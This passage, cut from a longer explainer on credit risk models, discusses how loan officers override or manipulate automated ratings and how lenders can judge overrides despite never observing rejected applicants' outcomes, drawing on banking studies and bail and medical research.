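Some lenders try to prevent bad overrides by forbidding them. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at one such bank, a large European lender. Its system rated each applicant from 1 (safest) to 24 and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the information they had entered and request a new rating.

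In one case, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one grade short of passing. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which gave a passing rating of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

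Officers made many more attempts when an application's first rating narrowly failed the cut-off. A second attempt may only correct a typing error, but honest mistakes would not explain why the increase in attempts moved to the new boundary when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009. Applications first rated 12 had passed under the old rule, but under the new one officers put them through the system 0.83 more times on average.

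Default rates are consistent with this. Before the change, among loans that finished exactly at the cut-off, 7.1% defaulted within a year if the officer had made one or two attempts and 12.2% if the officer had made more. The difference was not significant further from the cut-off. The applicant's first rating also predicted default but the later improvement did not, so the new information apparently had little value. Defaults were higher when officers had reduced a customer's recorded debts or expenses, which they could do by leaving items out, whereas adding income or assets would have required documents.

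Officers could earn bonuses of up to 25% of their salary, based on the loans they made and not on whether customers repaid. Their sales targets stayed the same when the tighter cut-off left them with fewer eligible customers. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

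An override log does not capture altered inputs. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so the loan to the customer with €23,000 of debts would appear as an approval that followed the model. Berg and colleagues could study the earlier attempts only because one risk-management system had saved them all. Officers were generally unaware of that system, and the bank had rarely used it.

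False inputs can also make a sound model look faulty. Someone checking the bank's records would find more defaults than expected among loans just above the cut-off and might conclude that the model underestimated their risk. Raising the PD for that grade would then penalise customers whose officers had entered accurate information.

### Adjusting the subjective answers

Officers can also influence a rating without entering a false figure, because many business credit models ask for their opinion. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. The banks' model combined financial data with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on topics such as management and business outlook. The officer chose each answer from options such as below average, average or above average. The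 officer could then override the calculated rating but had to give a written reason.

Most ratings also needed approval from a credit officer, whose pay didn't depend on the volume of lending. Loan officers proposed ratings about 0.2 grades higher when they knew that someone else would check them. That is equivalent to raising one client in five by a full grade.

The credit officers reversed about one override in six but hardly ever corrected ratings that loan officers had raised through the seven answers. Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this. When a rating needed approval, less experienced loan officers tended to inflate it with an override, while experienced ones relied more on the answers. The experienced loan officers would therefore look more accepting of the model in an override log, even though both groups inflated ratings by about the same amount.

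The banks did not assign these checks at random, so other differences between banks or officers might explain part of the inflation. At the one bank with many ratings of both kinds, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for officers' experience.

Unlike the altered debts at the European bank, these adjustments contained useful information. At the two banks with data on defaults, clients whose ratings the loan officer had raised were less likely to default than others with similar finances, even when the rating needed approval. The credit officers' corrections had no clear relationship with default. If a bank banned subjective answers to stop the inflation, it would lose some of this information.

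Officers can use the same discretion to keep a client's rating steady. *Information or Insurance?* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of nine Swiss banks, found that loan officers reversed one in five of the rating changes that resulted from new quantitative data. They reversed both improvements and deteriorations, and did so more often when the change would have had a larger effect on the client's interest rate. Their adjustments had limited power to predict loan performance. The study concludes that officers were partly insuring clients against changes in borrowing costs.

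Suppose a firm has a bad year and its rating is about to fall from 6 to 5 on a scale where 8 is safest. If the officer overrides the new rating, the bank has a record of the override and a written reason. If the officer instead changes the answer about management from "average" to "above average", the model may calculate a 6 again, and the bank has no record of an override. To find such cases, the bank can recalculate each rating with all seven answers set to average, as Brown and colleagues did in the later study, and compare the result with the rating the officer proposed. To detect altered financial data, it needs to keep every scoring attempt and compare the first with the last.

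## What does a high or low override rate show?

Lenders usually start with the override rate because they can calculate it long before they know how the loans turn out. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a booklet for bank examiners, notes that many scoring models predict repayment over 24 to 36 months and warns that waiting up to three years to check them may be unsafe. An override appears in the log the day a reviewer makes it. The rate is useful as a warning sign, but it is a poor measure of decision quality because careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate.

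### Why lenders limit overrides

A bank sets its cut-off expecting a certain level of losses from applicants above it. The FDIC chapter warns that a bank that approves people below the cut-off "has broken its odds" and may be taking more risk than it intended. If the bank does this often, it might as well have no cut-off, and its managers will struggle to tell whether the scoring system works.

Frequent overrides can also point to a fault in the model. In a 2003 San Francisco Fed collection of views, Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage wrote that overrides are most common when a score leaves out important risk factors. A high rate may therefore mean that the score needs to be rebuilt.

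According to the OCC booklet, banks generally set separate limits for low-side and high-side overrides. Neither the booklet nor the European Banking Authority (EBA) recommends a figure. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) cover banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. (LGD, or loss given default, is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.) Each bank must set a maximum override rate for each model and act when its staff exceed it. It must also limit how far an override can lower the estimated risk, but need not limit how far one can raise it.

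The specific numbers come from weaker sources. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, repeated a rumour that OCC examiners looked for discrimination when a lender's override rate passed 10%, but added that the examination procedures contained no such rule. A contributor to a BankersOnline forum described a bank that had moved from loan officers' judgement to automated underwriting. For a six-month trial, the bank limited low-side overrides to 15% and high-side overrides to 10%. It then compared the loans with its expectations and cut the limits to 10% and 5%.

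The lender with 10,000 applications would just meet those tighter limits, with a low-side rate of 10% and a high-side rate of 2%. Nobody could tell from these rates whether its 400 low-side approvals were good loans.

One bank's limit on overrides may mean little at another, because definitions differ. The OCC booklet counts credit decisions that contradict the score. In its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) for large banks it supervises, the European Central Bank (ECB) counts customers if staff have adjusted their ratings by hand for subjective reasons, including by changing the model's inputs. It leaves out customers who receive another firm's rating because that firm guarantees their debts. A bank whose officers often adjust borrowers' figures and then accept the new scores could have a high override rate by the ECB's definition and a rate close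 to zero by the OCC's.

### Deriving a limit from the model

*Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) proposed a way to calculate a limit on override rates instead of choosing one by intuition. Tasche, who then worked at Britain's financial regulator, focused mainly on ratings of companies and banks. Reviewers can override these ratings to correct a model's mistakes, but they can also do so to hide how risky a borrower is.

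If reviewers found every wrong rating and changed only those, the override rate would equal the share of ratings that were wrong. Reviewers can't find them all, so the rate of justified overrides should be lower than that share.

To use this limit, a bank needs to know what counts as a wrong rating. Nobody knows a firm's correct grade, and even the big rating agencies sometimes disagree. Tasche therefore compares the model with a perfect forecaster, which would need only two grades, one for borrowers who will default and one for those who won't. The comparison requires merging the model's grades into two groups, "risky" and "safe". Rating agencies already draw a similar line between speculative and investment grades. From 1983 to 2010, an average of 4.9% of the firms that Moody's rated speculative defaulted each year, compared with about 0.1% of those it rated investment grade.

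The best place for the line depends on the cost of each mistake. Tasche assumes that the lender charges just enough interest to cover its expected losses. Suppose 5% of borrowers default on loans of $10,000 and repay nothing. The lender must charge each borrower $500, which for simplicity it collects in advance. A default then costs it $9,500 (L), and turning away a good borrower costs it $500 (G). The break-even PD, G/(G + L), is 500/10,000, or 5%. This is also the average PD, so on these assumptions a borrower counts as "risky" if they are riskier than average.

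The model makes an error when a borrower in the safe group defaults or one in the risky group repays. Tasche calls the share of borrowers the model misclassifies the natural error rate, and proposes this rate as the limit on overrides.

### Calculating the natural error rate

The calculation is simplest if the scores of defaulters and repayers each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread. The line between risky and safe then falls halfway between the two groups' average scores, and the error rate depends only on the accuracy ratio (AR):

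natural error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹((AR + 1)/2)/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into the corresponding x. If the accuracy ratio is 0.5, (AR + 1)/2 is 0.75, the share of pairs in which the better borrower gets the better score. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, and dividing by √2 gives 0.477. Φ(−0.477) is 0.317, so the natural error rate is 31.7%. With an accuracy ratio of 0.7, it falls to 23.2%.

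The √2 appears because the accuracy ratio compares two borrowers' scores, which both vary, while the error rate compares one borrower's score with a fixed cutoff.

Real ratings come in grades and rarely follow a neat bell curve, so Tasche also tried a lopsided example with 17 grades.

| Accuracy ratio | Normal scores | 17 grades, 1% default | 17 grades, 10% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 42.2% |
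| 0.5 | 31.7% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| 0.7 | 23.2% | 20.6% | 26.0% |
| 0.9 | 12.2% | 11.8% | 13.1% |

The results are close enough for Tasche to recommend the formula as a rule of thumb. A bank can also work out the rate from the number of borrowers in each grade and the PD it assigns to that grade. This is useful for lending to large companies or other banks, where the bank may have too few defaults to measure the accuracy ratio directly.

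If reviewers exceed the limit, Tasche suggests that they may be changing correct ratings, or that the model may be worse at ranking borrowers than the bank believed. The bank should then compare the model's actual ranking power with the power implied by its probabilities of default. If the bank has too few defaults to make this comparison, it should interview the reviewers about their reasons.

### Why the limit is so loose

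Suppose 10,000 borrowers have a default rate of 5%, and the model's accuracy ratio is 0.5. With normally distributed scores, Tasche's method sorts them as follows.

| | Default | Repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 342 | 3,009 | 3,351 |
| Safe | 158 | 6,491 | 6,649 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model misclassifies 3,167 borrowers, and 95% of them were rated risky but repaid. Tasche acknowledges that reviewers can't identify most of these borrowers in advance and should reclassify only the clearest cases.

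Most of these ratings weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense, because about 90% of borrowers in the risky group are expected to repay. If a model gives a borrower a 10% probability of default and the borrower repays, the estimate may have been exactly right. A reviewer should change it only with evidence that sets this borrower apart from others with the same score.

If reviewers had such evidence for one error in ten and changed no other ratings, they would override 3.2% of ratings with this model and 2.3% with a model whose accuracy ratio was 0.7. If they had evidence for one error in five, they would override 6.3% with the first, weaker model. In this example, the override rate depends more on what the reviewers know than on the quality of the model.

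The limit also depends heavily on where the line between safe and risky borrowers is drawn. A bank that called all 10,000 borrowers safe would make only 500 errors, or 5%. Tasche's line produces far more errors because it minimises their total cost, not their number, and a missed default costs much more than turning away a good borrower. Minimising cost is sensible, but a lender with different costs would get a different "natural" rate from the same model.

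The result also assumes that the model's PDs are accurate on average, because otherwise reviewers will also make overrides to correct the general level of risk. The limit applies only to fundamental changes, from risky to safe or the reverse. Harding and Vasconcelos studied managers who changed 45% of ratings, mostly by small amounts. It would be unfair to compare that rate with the limit, which it would exceed for any model with an accuracy ratio above about 0.14. Tasche advises banks to discourage small overrides altogether.

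For consumer lending, the limit is too high to be much use, because reviewers could make many bad decisions without coming near it. The lender with 10,000 applications has an override rate of 5.2%, which would exceed the limit only if its model had an accuracy ratio of about 0.98. The Home Credit model in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment had a ratio of 0.58, which gives a limit of about 28%.

### Is a low rate good news?

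Tasche is less worried by a low override rate than by a high one. A low rate may mean that reviewers missed errors, but it may also mean that the model is better than the bank expected. Tasche suggests that the bank confirm, perhaps through an internal audit, that staff are following the override procedure. If they are, the bank could consider changing its PDs to reflect a more powerful model.

Taking a low override rate as a sign of a better model seems risky. Reviewers can't identify most errors, so even excellent reviewers will usually stay far below the override limit. A bank that interpreted every low rate this way would soon have too much confidence in its model. An audit may not prevent this, because a reviewer can complete every required form without looking hard at the applicant.

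Research on automation bias suggests a more worrying explanation: reviewers may have stopped checking. Both explanations can be true, since a model that is usually right encourages complacency. A better model could therefore make fewer errors but leave reviewers less likely to catch those that remain.

Contributors to the San Francisco Fed's collection raised similar concerns about mortgages. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit, wrote that second reviews of rejected applicants could appear merely to confirm the original decision. Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, suggested that lenders might be too reluctant to overrule a model because a proper review takes effort. They might also fear that investors won't buy a mortgage that the model first rejected. In that case, a reviewer might read the file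 carefully, disagree with the model and still reject the applicant.

Overrides can also happen outside the lender. Dan Immergluck of Grand Valley State University warned in the same collection that a lender could leave overrides to its mortgage brokers and have few or none of its own to report.

### The same rate with opposite results

Suppose two teams each review 10,000 recommendations and make 520 overrides, 400 low-side and 120 high-side. The break-even PD is 10%, so an override to approve is right if the applicant's PD, given all the evidence, is below 10%, and an override to decline is right if it is above 10%. One team makes 360 right overrides and 160 wrong ones, while the other makes 160 right and 360 wrong.

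To keep the sums simple, suppose every applicant in these cases has a true PD of either 8% or 12%. With the gains and losses from the nurse's loan, each right override leaves the bank $100 better off on average than following the model, and each wrong one costs it $100. The first team therefore gains its bank $20,000, and the second loses its bank $20,000.

Both teams have an override rate of 5.2%, so any limit on the rate would apply equally to both. A tighter limit might force the first team to give up some correct overrides, while the second could comply by dropping some of its correct overrides and keeping all the wrong ones.

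This is why the OCC told banks in 1997 to review how overrides perform as well as how many there are. Performance is difficult to review because the lender never sees whether the people it rejected would have repaid. But the lender can still learn more from its override log by breaking the rate down.

### Direction

If reviewers raise far more ratings than they lower, Tasche suggests checking whether the model overestimates risk. If reviewers mostly lower ratings, the model may underestimate risk. In Harding and Vasconcelos's data, 62% of managers' changes were towards riskier grades, which could mean the scorecard was too optimistic.

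The bank's rules could produce the same imbalance. Some banks allow only downgrades, and the EBA's guidelines limit how far a change can lower estimated risk but not how far it can raise it. Fear of blame also discourages reviewers from approving applicants the model rejects. A bank can compare the model's PDs with actual defaults to test whether the model underestimates risk. If the PDs are accurate, the imbalance probably comes from the reviewers or the bank's rules.

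### Distance from the cut-off

Since strong evidence is rare, sound overrides should become less common further from the cut-off. An illustrative table in the OCC booklet has this pattern. The table doesn't include the cut-off, but the approval rate jumps at a score of 650. The lender approves 15% of applicants who score 625 to 649, 9% of those who score 600 to 624, and 4% of those who score below 600.

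Many approvals far below the cut-off may mean that reviewers are ignoring the score, but there may also be a good reason for them. For example, if a bank begins lending to recent immigrants, the model may give them low scores because their credit histories are short, while reviewers may have foreign bank records that show years of reliable payments. The bank can detect such a change in its applicants with what the OCC calls a population stability report, which compares the scores of current applicants with those of the people whose data the modeller used to build the scorecard.

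A cluster of overrides just below the cut-off is normal, but a reviewer with a sales target would also look there for extra loans. The OCC suggests comparing these overrides with loans just above the cut-off, and expects the overrides to do better. In its example they did worse, with 8% of the loans scoring 625 to 649 going bad, compared with 5% of those scoring 650 to 674. But the lower band has only 60 loans, so the gap is about two extra bad loans and could easily be chance. The OCC's standard is also stricter than it needs to be. If the cut-off is at the break-even PD, an override that performs as well as a loan just above it is good enough.

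### Reviewer

Banks typically track overrides by analyst, according to the OCC, and large differences between analysts can reveal poor training or favouritism. They can also result from how the bank assigns applications, since some banks use the score to decide which go to senior underwriters and which to junior ones.

Suppose a senior and a junior underwriter both override 12% of cases near the cut-off and 2% of the rest. Borderline cases make up 80% of the senior underwriter's files and 20% of the junior one's. The senior underwriter's overall override rate is therefore 10% and the junior one's is 4%, although they treat similar cases alike. To compare them fairly, the bank should compare their rates within each score band or assign files at random. The lenders that Liu and Chen and colleagues studied assigned files at random.

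Override rates also vary widely by chance when each analyst reviews few recommendations. If every analyst has a 5% chance of overriding each recommendation and reviews 50 of them, about one analyst in 13 will make no overrides, and about one in ten will have a rate of 10% or more. A manager who questions only the analysts at the top and bottom of a monthly ranking will often be asking them to explain differences that are due to chance.

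### Stated reason

FICO's guide *Model Management Best Practices* advises lenders to give every override a reason code and to avoid vague codes like "general" or "miscellaneous". Specific codes can help a lender improve its model. If many reviewers cite an upcoming return from parental leave when they approve applicants like the nurse, the lender could add expected income to the scorecard, and most of those overrides would no longer be necessary.

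A sudden rise in one override reason may follow a new policy. If the bank agrees to offer loans to a local hospital's staff and tells reviewers to be flexible, "stable employer" will appear more often. The rise may also mean that reviewers have learned which reason their managers never question. The EBA wants banks to provide a list of reasons where possible, which makes them easier to count, but a reviewer with an unusual reason may then pick the closest option. Managers need to read some of the files to find out what reviewers mean by a common reason.

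### Time

A rising override rate may be an early sign that the model no longer fits its applicants. But the FDIC accepts that overrides may rise temporarily when a bank introduces a new scoring system, until staff have reasonable confidence in it. Raising the cut-off can also raise the rate, even if reviewers behave as before. If a bank moves its cut-off from 640 to 660 and a reviewer keeps approving reliable applicants who score 650, those approvals now count as low-side overrides.

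A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. The bank may have added the missing information to its model, or reviewers may have grown tired of explaining their disagreements. The OCC recommends keeping a chronology log, a dated list of events such as new cut-offs, marketing campaigns, changes in override policy and rising unemployment. If the rate dropped in the week the bank began requiring a manager's signature for each override, a change to the model is unlikely to be the reason.

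Combining the breakdowns narrows down the possible causes. Suppose a lender's low-side override rate rises from 6% to 10% over three months. If it rises for nearly every reviewer and in every score band, the likely causes are model drift, a new type of applicant or a change of policy. If the increase comes from three reviewers, on applications scoring just below the cut-off and in the last week of each month, the manager has good reason to suspect a sales target. The manager should still check where the applications came from, because those three reviewers may handle loans for car dealers, who send in most of their applications at the end of the month.

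## How can overrides be judged when rejected applicants never show whether they would have repaid?

Breaking down an override log can suggest which overrides to look into, but whether an override was right depends on whether the applicant would have repaid. If a reviewer approves the nurse against the model's recommendation, the lender will eventually see whether she repays. It never learns this about applicants it turns down. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which outcomes, or "labels", anyone can observe.

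Repayment records therefore exist for low-side overrides but not for high-side ones. The same gap affects model testing. Research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing a credit algorithm only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy for all applicants.

### The 400 loans made against the score

Suppose the lender with 10,000 applications waits until each of its loans has been repaid or has defaulted. Of the 400 applicants whom reviewers approved against the model's recommendation, 48 (12%) have defaulted. The lender could compare this default rate with any of three others.

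| Benchmark | Default rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All approved loans | 4% | Were these loans riskier than the lender's average loan? |
| The model's prediction for these 400 | 18% | Did these borrowers do better than their scores implied? |
| Break-even | 10% | Did these loans make money? |

Comparing the overrides only with the 4% is unfair to the reviewers, because nearly all the lender's other loans went to applicants above the cut-off, who should be safer. Even if reviewers chose so well that only 9% of their overrides defaulted, a manager making this comparison would think they had done badly, although those loans would have made money.

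The model's predicted default rate of 18% is more useful for judging how well the reviewers chose. At that rate, 72 of the borrowers would have defaulted, but only 48 did. Either the reviewers picked out the better risks among applicants with low scores, or the model overestimates the risk of everyone below the cut-off. The lender can't tell which, because it made no other loans to applicants below the cut-off.

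The overrides still fell $40,000 short of breaking even, because the 352 repaid loans earned $176,000 and the 48 defaults cost $216,000. If the reviewers had followed the model, the lender would have made no gain or loss on these applicants. The reviewers may be good at finding the best of the rejected applicants but too willing to approve them.

Forty-eight defaults are also too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true default rates that fit the data, runs from about 9% to 15%. It excludes 4% and 18% but includes the break-even rate of 10%. The lender can therefore be fairly sure that these borrowers did better than the model predicted, but not that lending to them loses money. If the default rate stayed at 12%, the lender would need just over 1,000 such loans before the interval excluded break-even. These calculations assume that the defaults are independent.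 If a single factory closure caused ten of them, the interval should be wider.

The average can also combine overrides with very different results. Perhaps 200 of the loans had a default rate of 6% and made $40,000, while the other 200 had a rate of 18% and lost $80,000. The lender should then keep making the first kind of override and stop making the second. To tell them apart, it needs to break down the results by reviewer, reason and score, although each smaller group will have a wider interval.

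### The 120 applicants nobody lent to

Whether the 120 high-side overrides saved money depends on how many of the applicants would have defaulted. The overrides cost the lender $60,000 in lost earnings if all 120 would have repaid, and saved it $540,000 if all would have defaulted. After including the $40,000 loss on the low-side loans, the net effect of the reviewers' 520 overrides was between a $100,000 loss and a $500,000 gain.

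The lender can narrow this range by looking at approved applicants with the same scores as the 120, but this assumes that the reviewers' reasons for rejecting the 120 had nothing to do with risk. Whether they did is what the lender wanted to find out. Suppose the approved applicants defaulted 5% of the time. At that rate, six of the 120 would have defaulted, and rejecting them all cost the lender $30,000. But if the reviewers had found forged payslips, the true default rate might be 60%.

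More advanced statistics don't remove this problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the decision-maker saw information that nobody recorded, the data may support only a range of answers. To get a single answer, the paper assumes that approval was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded facts, and that every type of person had some chance of approval.

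The second assumption can fail even if the reviewers knew nothing extra. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for selection often don't work in these settings, even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. Such corrections typically give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but a bank that has never lent to anyone with a recent bankruptcy has no such borrowers in its data.

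### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

If a lender assigns applications to reviewers at random, a lenient reviewer's loans can show what would have happened to some of the people a strict reviewer rejects. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 applications. The lenient one approves 700 applicants, of whom 42 default, and the strict one approves 600, of whom 30 default. Because the two groups of applicants were alike on average, the 12 extra defaults can be attributed to the lenient reviewer's 100 extra loans. The 12% default rate on those loans is above break-even, so the strict reviewer was right to reject such applicants.

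Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in judges' leniency to compare their bail decisions with an algorithm's. The method starts with people the most lenient judges released, since their later behaviour is known. The algorithm then rejects the riskiest of them until it is as strict as the stricter judges. In the lending example, it would reject 100 of the lenient reviewer's 700 borrowers. If 24 of the remaining 600 had defaulted, the algorithm would have avoided 18 defaults, while the strict reviewer avoided only 12.

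*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites work by Kleinberg and colleagues as influential evidence that an algorithm can substantially outperform a judge working alone. However, that work's method can test extra rejections but not extra approvals, because nobody knows how the people detained by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released.

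*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) applied these ideas to a British lender that made small loans, averaging about £290, at annual interest rates of around 600%. The paper mainly tests for bias against groups of applicants, but its results also show how well examiners chose borrowers. Branches assigned 45,507 first-time applicants to 254 examiners by a blind rotation, which was effectively random among examiners who could serve applicants of a given nationality. Examiners could approve or reject anyone above a minimum credit score. Applicants assigned to the most lenient examiner were 36 percentage points more likely to get a loan than those assigned to the strictest.

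Borrowers at the margin, who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one, defaulted on 44.7% of their first loans. The average for all borrowers was 35.0%. A lender looking at defaults would probably tell its lenient examiners to be stricter, but that would have been a mistake. The marginal borrowers brought in £331 each, compared with £267 for the average borrower, because most of the profit came from customers who later topped up their loans or took new ones. (These figures leave out the lender's running costs.)

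The examiners' bonuses depended on how many loans they made and how many defaulted within a few months. They were fairly good at avoiding early defaults. Compared with the most lenient fifth of examiners, the next fifth rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants and had a default rate 2.3 points lower. An algorithm using only information the lender could lawfully consider would have cut defaults by 4.1 points with the same number of rejections. But the stricter examiners also made the lender £29 less profit per applicant, while an algorithm that ranked people by expected profit would have made £33 more. Much of what looks like poor judgement here resulted from bonuses that weren't tied to profit.

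Besides random assignment, the comparison requires that reviewers affect the result only by approving or rejecting the loan. That was plausible at the British lender, where examiners had no say over the amount or price, but not at the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied, where officers changed both. Reviewers must also broadly agree about who the better applicants are, so that a lenient reviewer would approve anyone a strict one approves. If the strict reviewer approves some people whom the lenient one would reject, the 12 extra defaults in the example can no longer be attributed to a clear group of 100 borrowers.

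Precision is a bigger obstacle for most lenders. With 1,000 applications per reviewer, chance could move the 12% in the example by about 16 points in either direction. High-side overrides are especially hard to study because they are rare. The 120 rejections are 2% of the 6,000 applicants the model would approve. If the lender used differences between its reviewers to estimate what share of all 6,000 would have defaulted, an error of 0.1 percentage points would change the estimate for the 120 by five points.

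### Do frequent overriders do worse?

Angelova and colleagues adapted the leniency design to study overrides. They examined bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. A judge might do so because they assess risk differently or because they want to release more people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

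Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so it was unknown whether they would have missed a court date or been arrested again if released. The researchers looked at how this misconduct among low-scoring defendants changed from strict judges to lenient ones, then projected the trend to a hypothetical judge who released them all.

Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen overrides at random. These results depend heavily on the random assignment of judges. Without it, and with no assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

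The projection would be easier for applicants above the cut-off than for those below it. Reviewers approve almost everyone above the cut-off, so projecting to an imaginary reviewer who approves them all requires little extrapolation. Below the cut-off, even a lenient reviewer may approve only one applicant in five, and the lender would have to guess about the other four from a trend among the few who were approved.

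Bail law also gives judges a single aim, which makes their mistakes easier to define than a loan officer's. When two judges released the same share of defendants, Angelova and colleagues could treat the one whose released defendants committed more misconduct as less skilled. A loan officer with more defaults at the same approval rate isn't necessarily less skilled, because that officer may have charged borrowers more or won customers who will borrow again.

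The closest test of whether frequent overriders make worse decisions comes from hiring. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall. An employer never learns how rejected candidates would have performed, but it can compare all the people each manager hired. The finding suggests that many of the managers' overrides were mistakes. However, a manager who gets weak applicants could both override more and make worse hires, so the comparison is fair only if the managers chose from similar applicants.

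A lender can make reviewers' caseloads comparable on average by assigning applications at random. It should then compare reviewers by profit per application received, counting each rejection as zero profit. The default rate on approved loans would be a poor measure, since a reviewer could lower it by rejecting nearly everyone.

The relationship between how often people override a model and how well they do it may not hold everywhere. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse, and for defendants with similar risk scores and recorded characteristics. It would therefore have been hard to tell the two groups apart from an override log. The better judges appeared to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. The others were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had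 committed a serious violent offence while on release.

### Decisions that no attitude to risk can explain

A reviewer whose decisions look wrong may have different aims from the lender's, or know things that aren't in the data. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that without further assumptions, these two explanations can account for any pattern of decisions. To detect mistakes, a researcher has to assume that some facts matter to the reviewer only as signs of risk, and needs limits on how many rejected applicants could have repaid. Randomly assigning applicants to reviewers can provide those limits.

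The test then looks for approved groups that are riskier than rejected ones. Suppose an analyst approves applicants with one year in their jobs, and 14% of them default. The analyst also rejects applicants with five years in their jobs, and loans by more lenient colleagues show that at most 9% of that group would default. If the analyst had a consistent limit on acceptable risk, everyone approved would be below it and everyone rejected would be above it, so the approved group could not be riskier on average, whatever private information the analyst had. As long as time in the job matters only as a sign of risk, the analyst must be misjudging that risk.

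Rambachan applied the test to bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about which defendants would miss court. These judges underestimated the difference in risk between clearly safe and clearly risky defendants. In simulations, letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases did at least as well as leaving them to the judges. Letting it decide every case could be better or worse, depending on how much weight was given to avoiding unnecessary jailing.

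The 20% is a minimum, because a judge can make many errors without producing an order that is clearly wrong. The approach also avoids some assumptions behind Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison, which pooled all the judges. Rambachan points out that pooling required treating the judges as having the same aims and similar private information.

The main difficulty in credit is finding a fact that matters only as a sign of risk. A reviewer may accept a riskier firm because it keeps large deposits at the bank, just as the trade creditors in Costello and colleagues' study seemed to accept late payment in return for sales. A bank could reduce this problem by limiting the comparison to loans of the same type, size and price for customers who have no other business with it.

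### Testing for information the model lacks

Another approach is to test whether reviewers' decisions contain useful information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a test. It uses pairs of people who are identical in every fact the algorithm uses but whom the expert treated differently, and swaps the expert's decisions within each pair. If the expert knew nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, a swap should be as likely to help as to hurt. If swaps usually make the decisions worse, the expert was using information beyond those inputs.

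They tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors use a score based on nine facts to help decide whether to admit such patients. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time, counting an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment or otherwise came to harm. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time while missing almost none of the serious cases.

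Even so, the doctors knew something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on every fact the score uses, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs, reduced it in two and left it unchanged in the rest. One likely example of what the doctors knew is whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

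The researchers could run this test because they knew what happened to nearly everyone. If a doctor wrongly sent a patient home, the patient might return within 30 days, and hospital records would show it. If a bank rejects one of two identical applicants, it knows only how the other repaid, so it can't tell whether a swap would have been better. The closest equivalent to a readmission record is a credit bureau's report on how the rejected applicant repaid another lender. But that loan may have been smaller or cheaper, and many rejected applicants won't have found another loan.

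A lender can avoid the problem by testing risk ratings instead of approvals. If reviewers record their own probability of default (PD) for every applicant, the lender can pair approved borrowers who have the same model PD, swap the reviewers' figures within each pair and check whether the predictions get worse. Brown and colleagues studied much the same question at Swiss banks and found that clients whose ratings an officer had raised defaulted less than others with similar finances. Such tests cover only people who got loans. They also assume that the rating didn't affect repayment, which may be false if borrowers with better ratings got larger loans or lower rates.

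Useful information doesn't always improve a decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that tests like Alur and colleagues' therefore overstate the value of human review. They propose measuring how much better the best decision is than the model's, given the reviewer's evidence. They prove that this gain, averaged over everything the reviewer might find, equals the value of consulting the reviewer.

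By this measure, the nurse's letter is worth $100, because it turns a rejection into a loan that earns $100 on average. For an applicant with a PD of 40%, the same letter would change the PD by more but be worth nothing, because the bank would still reject the application.

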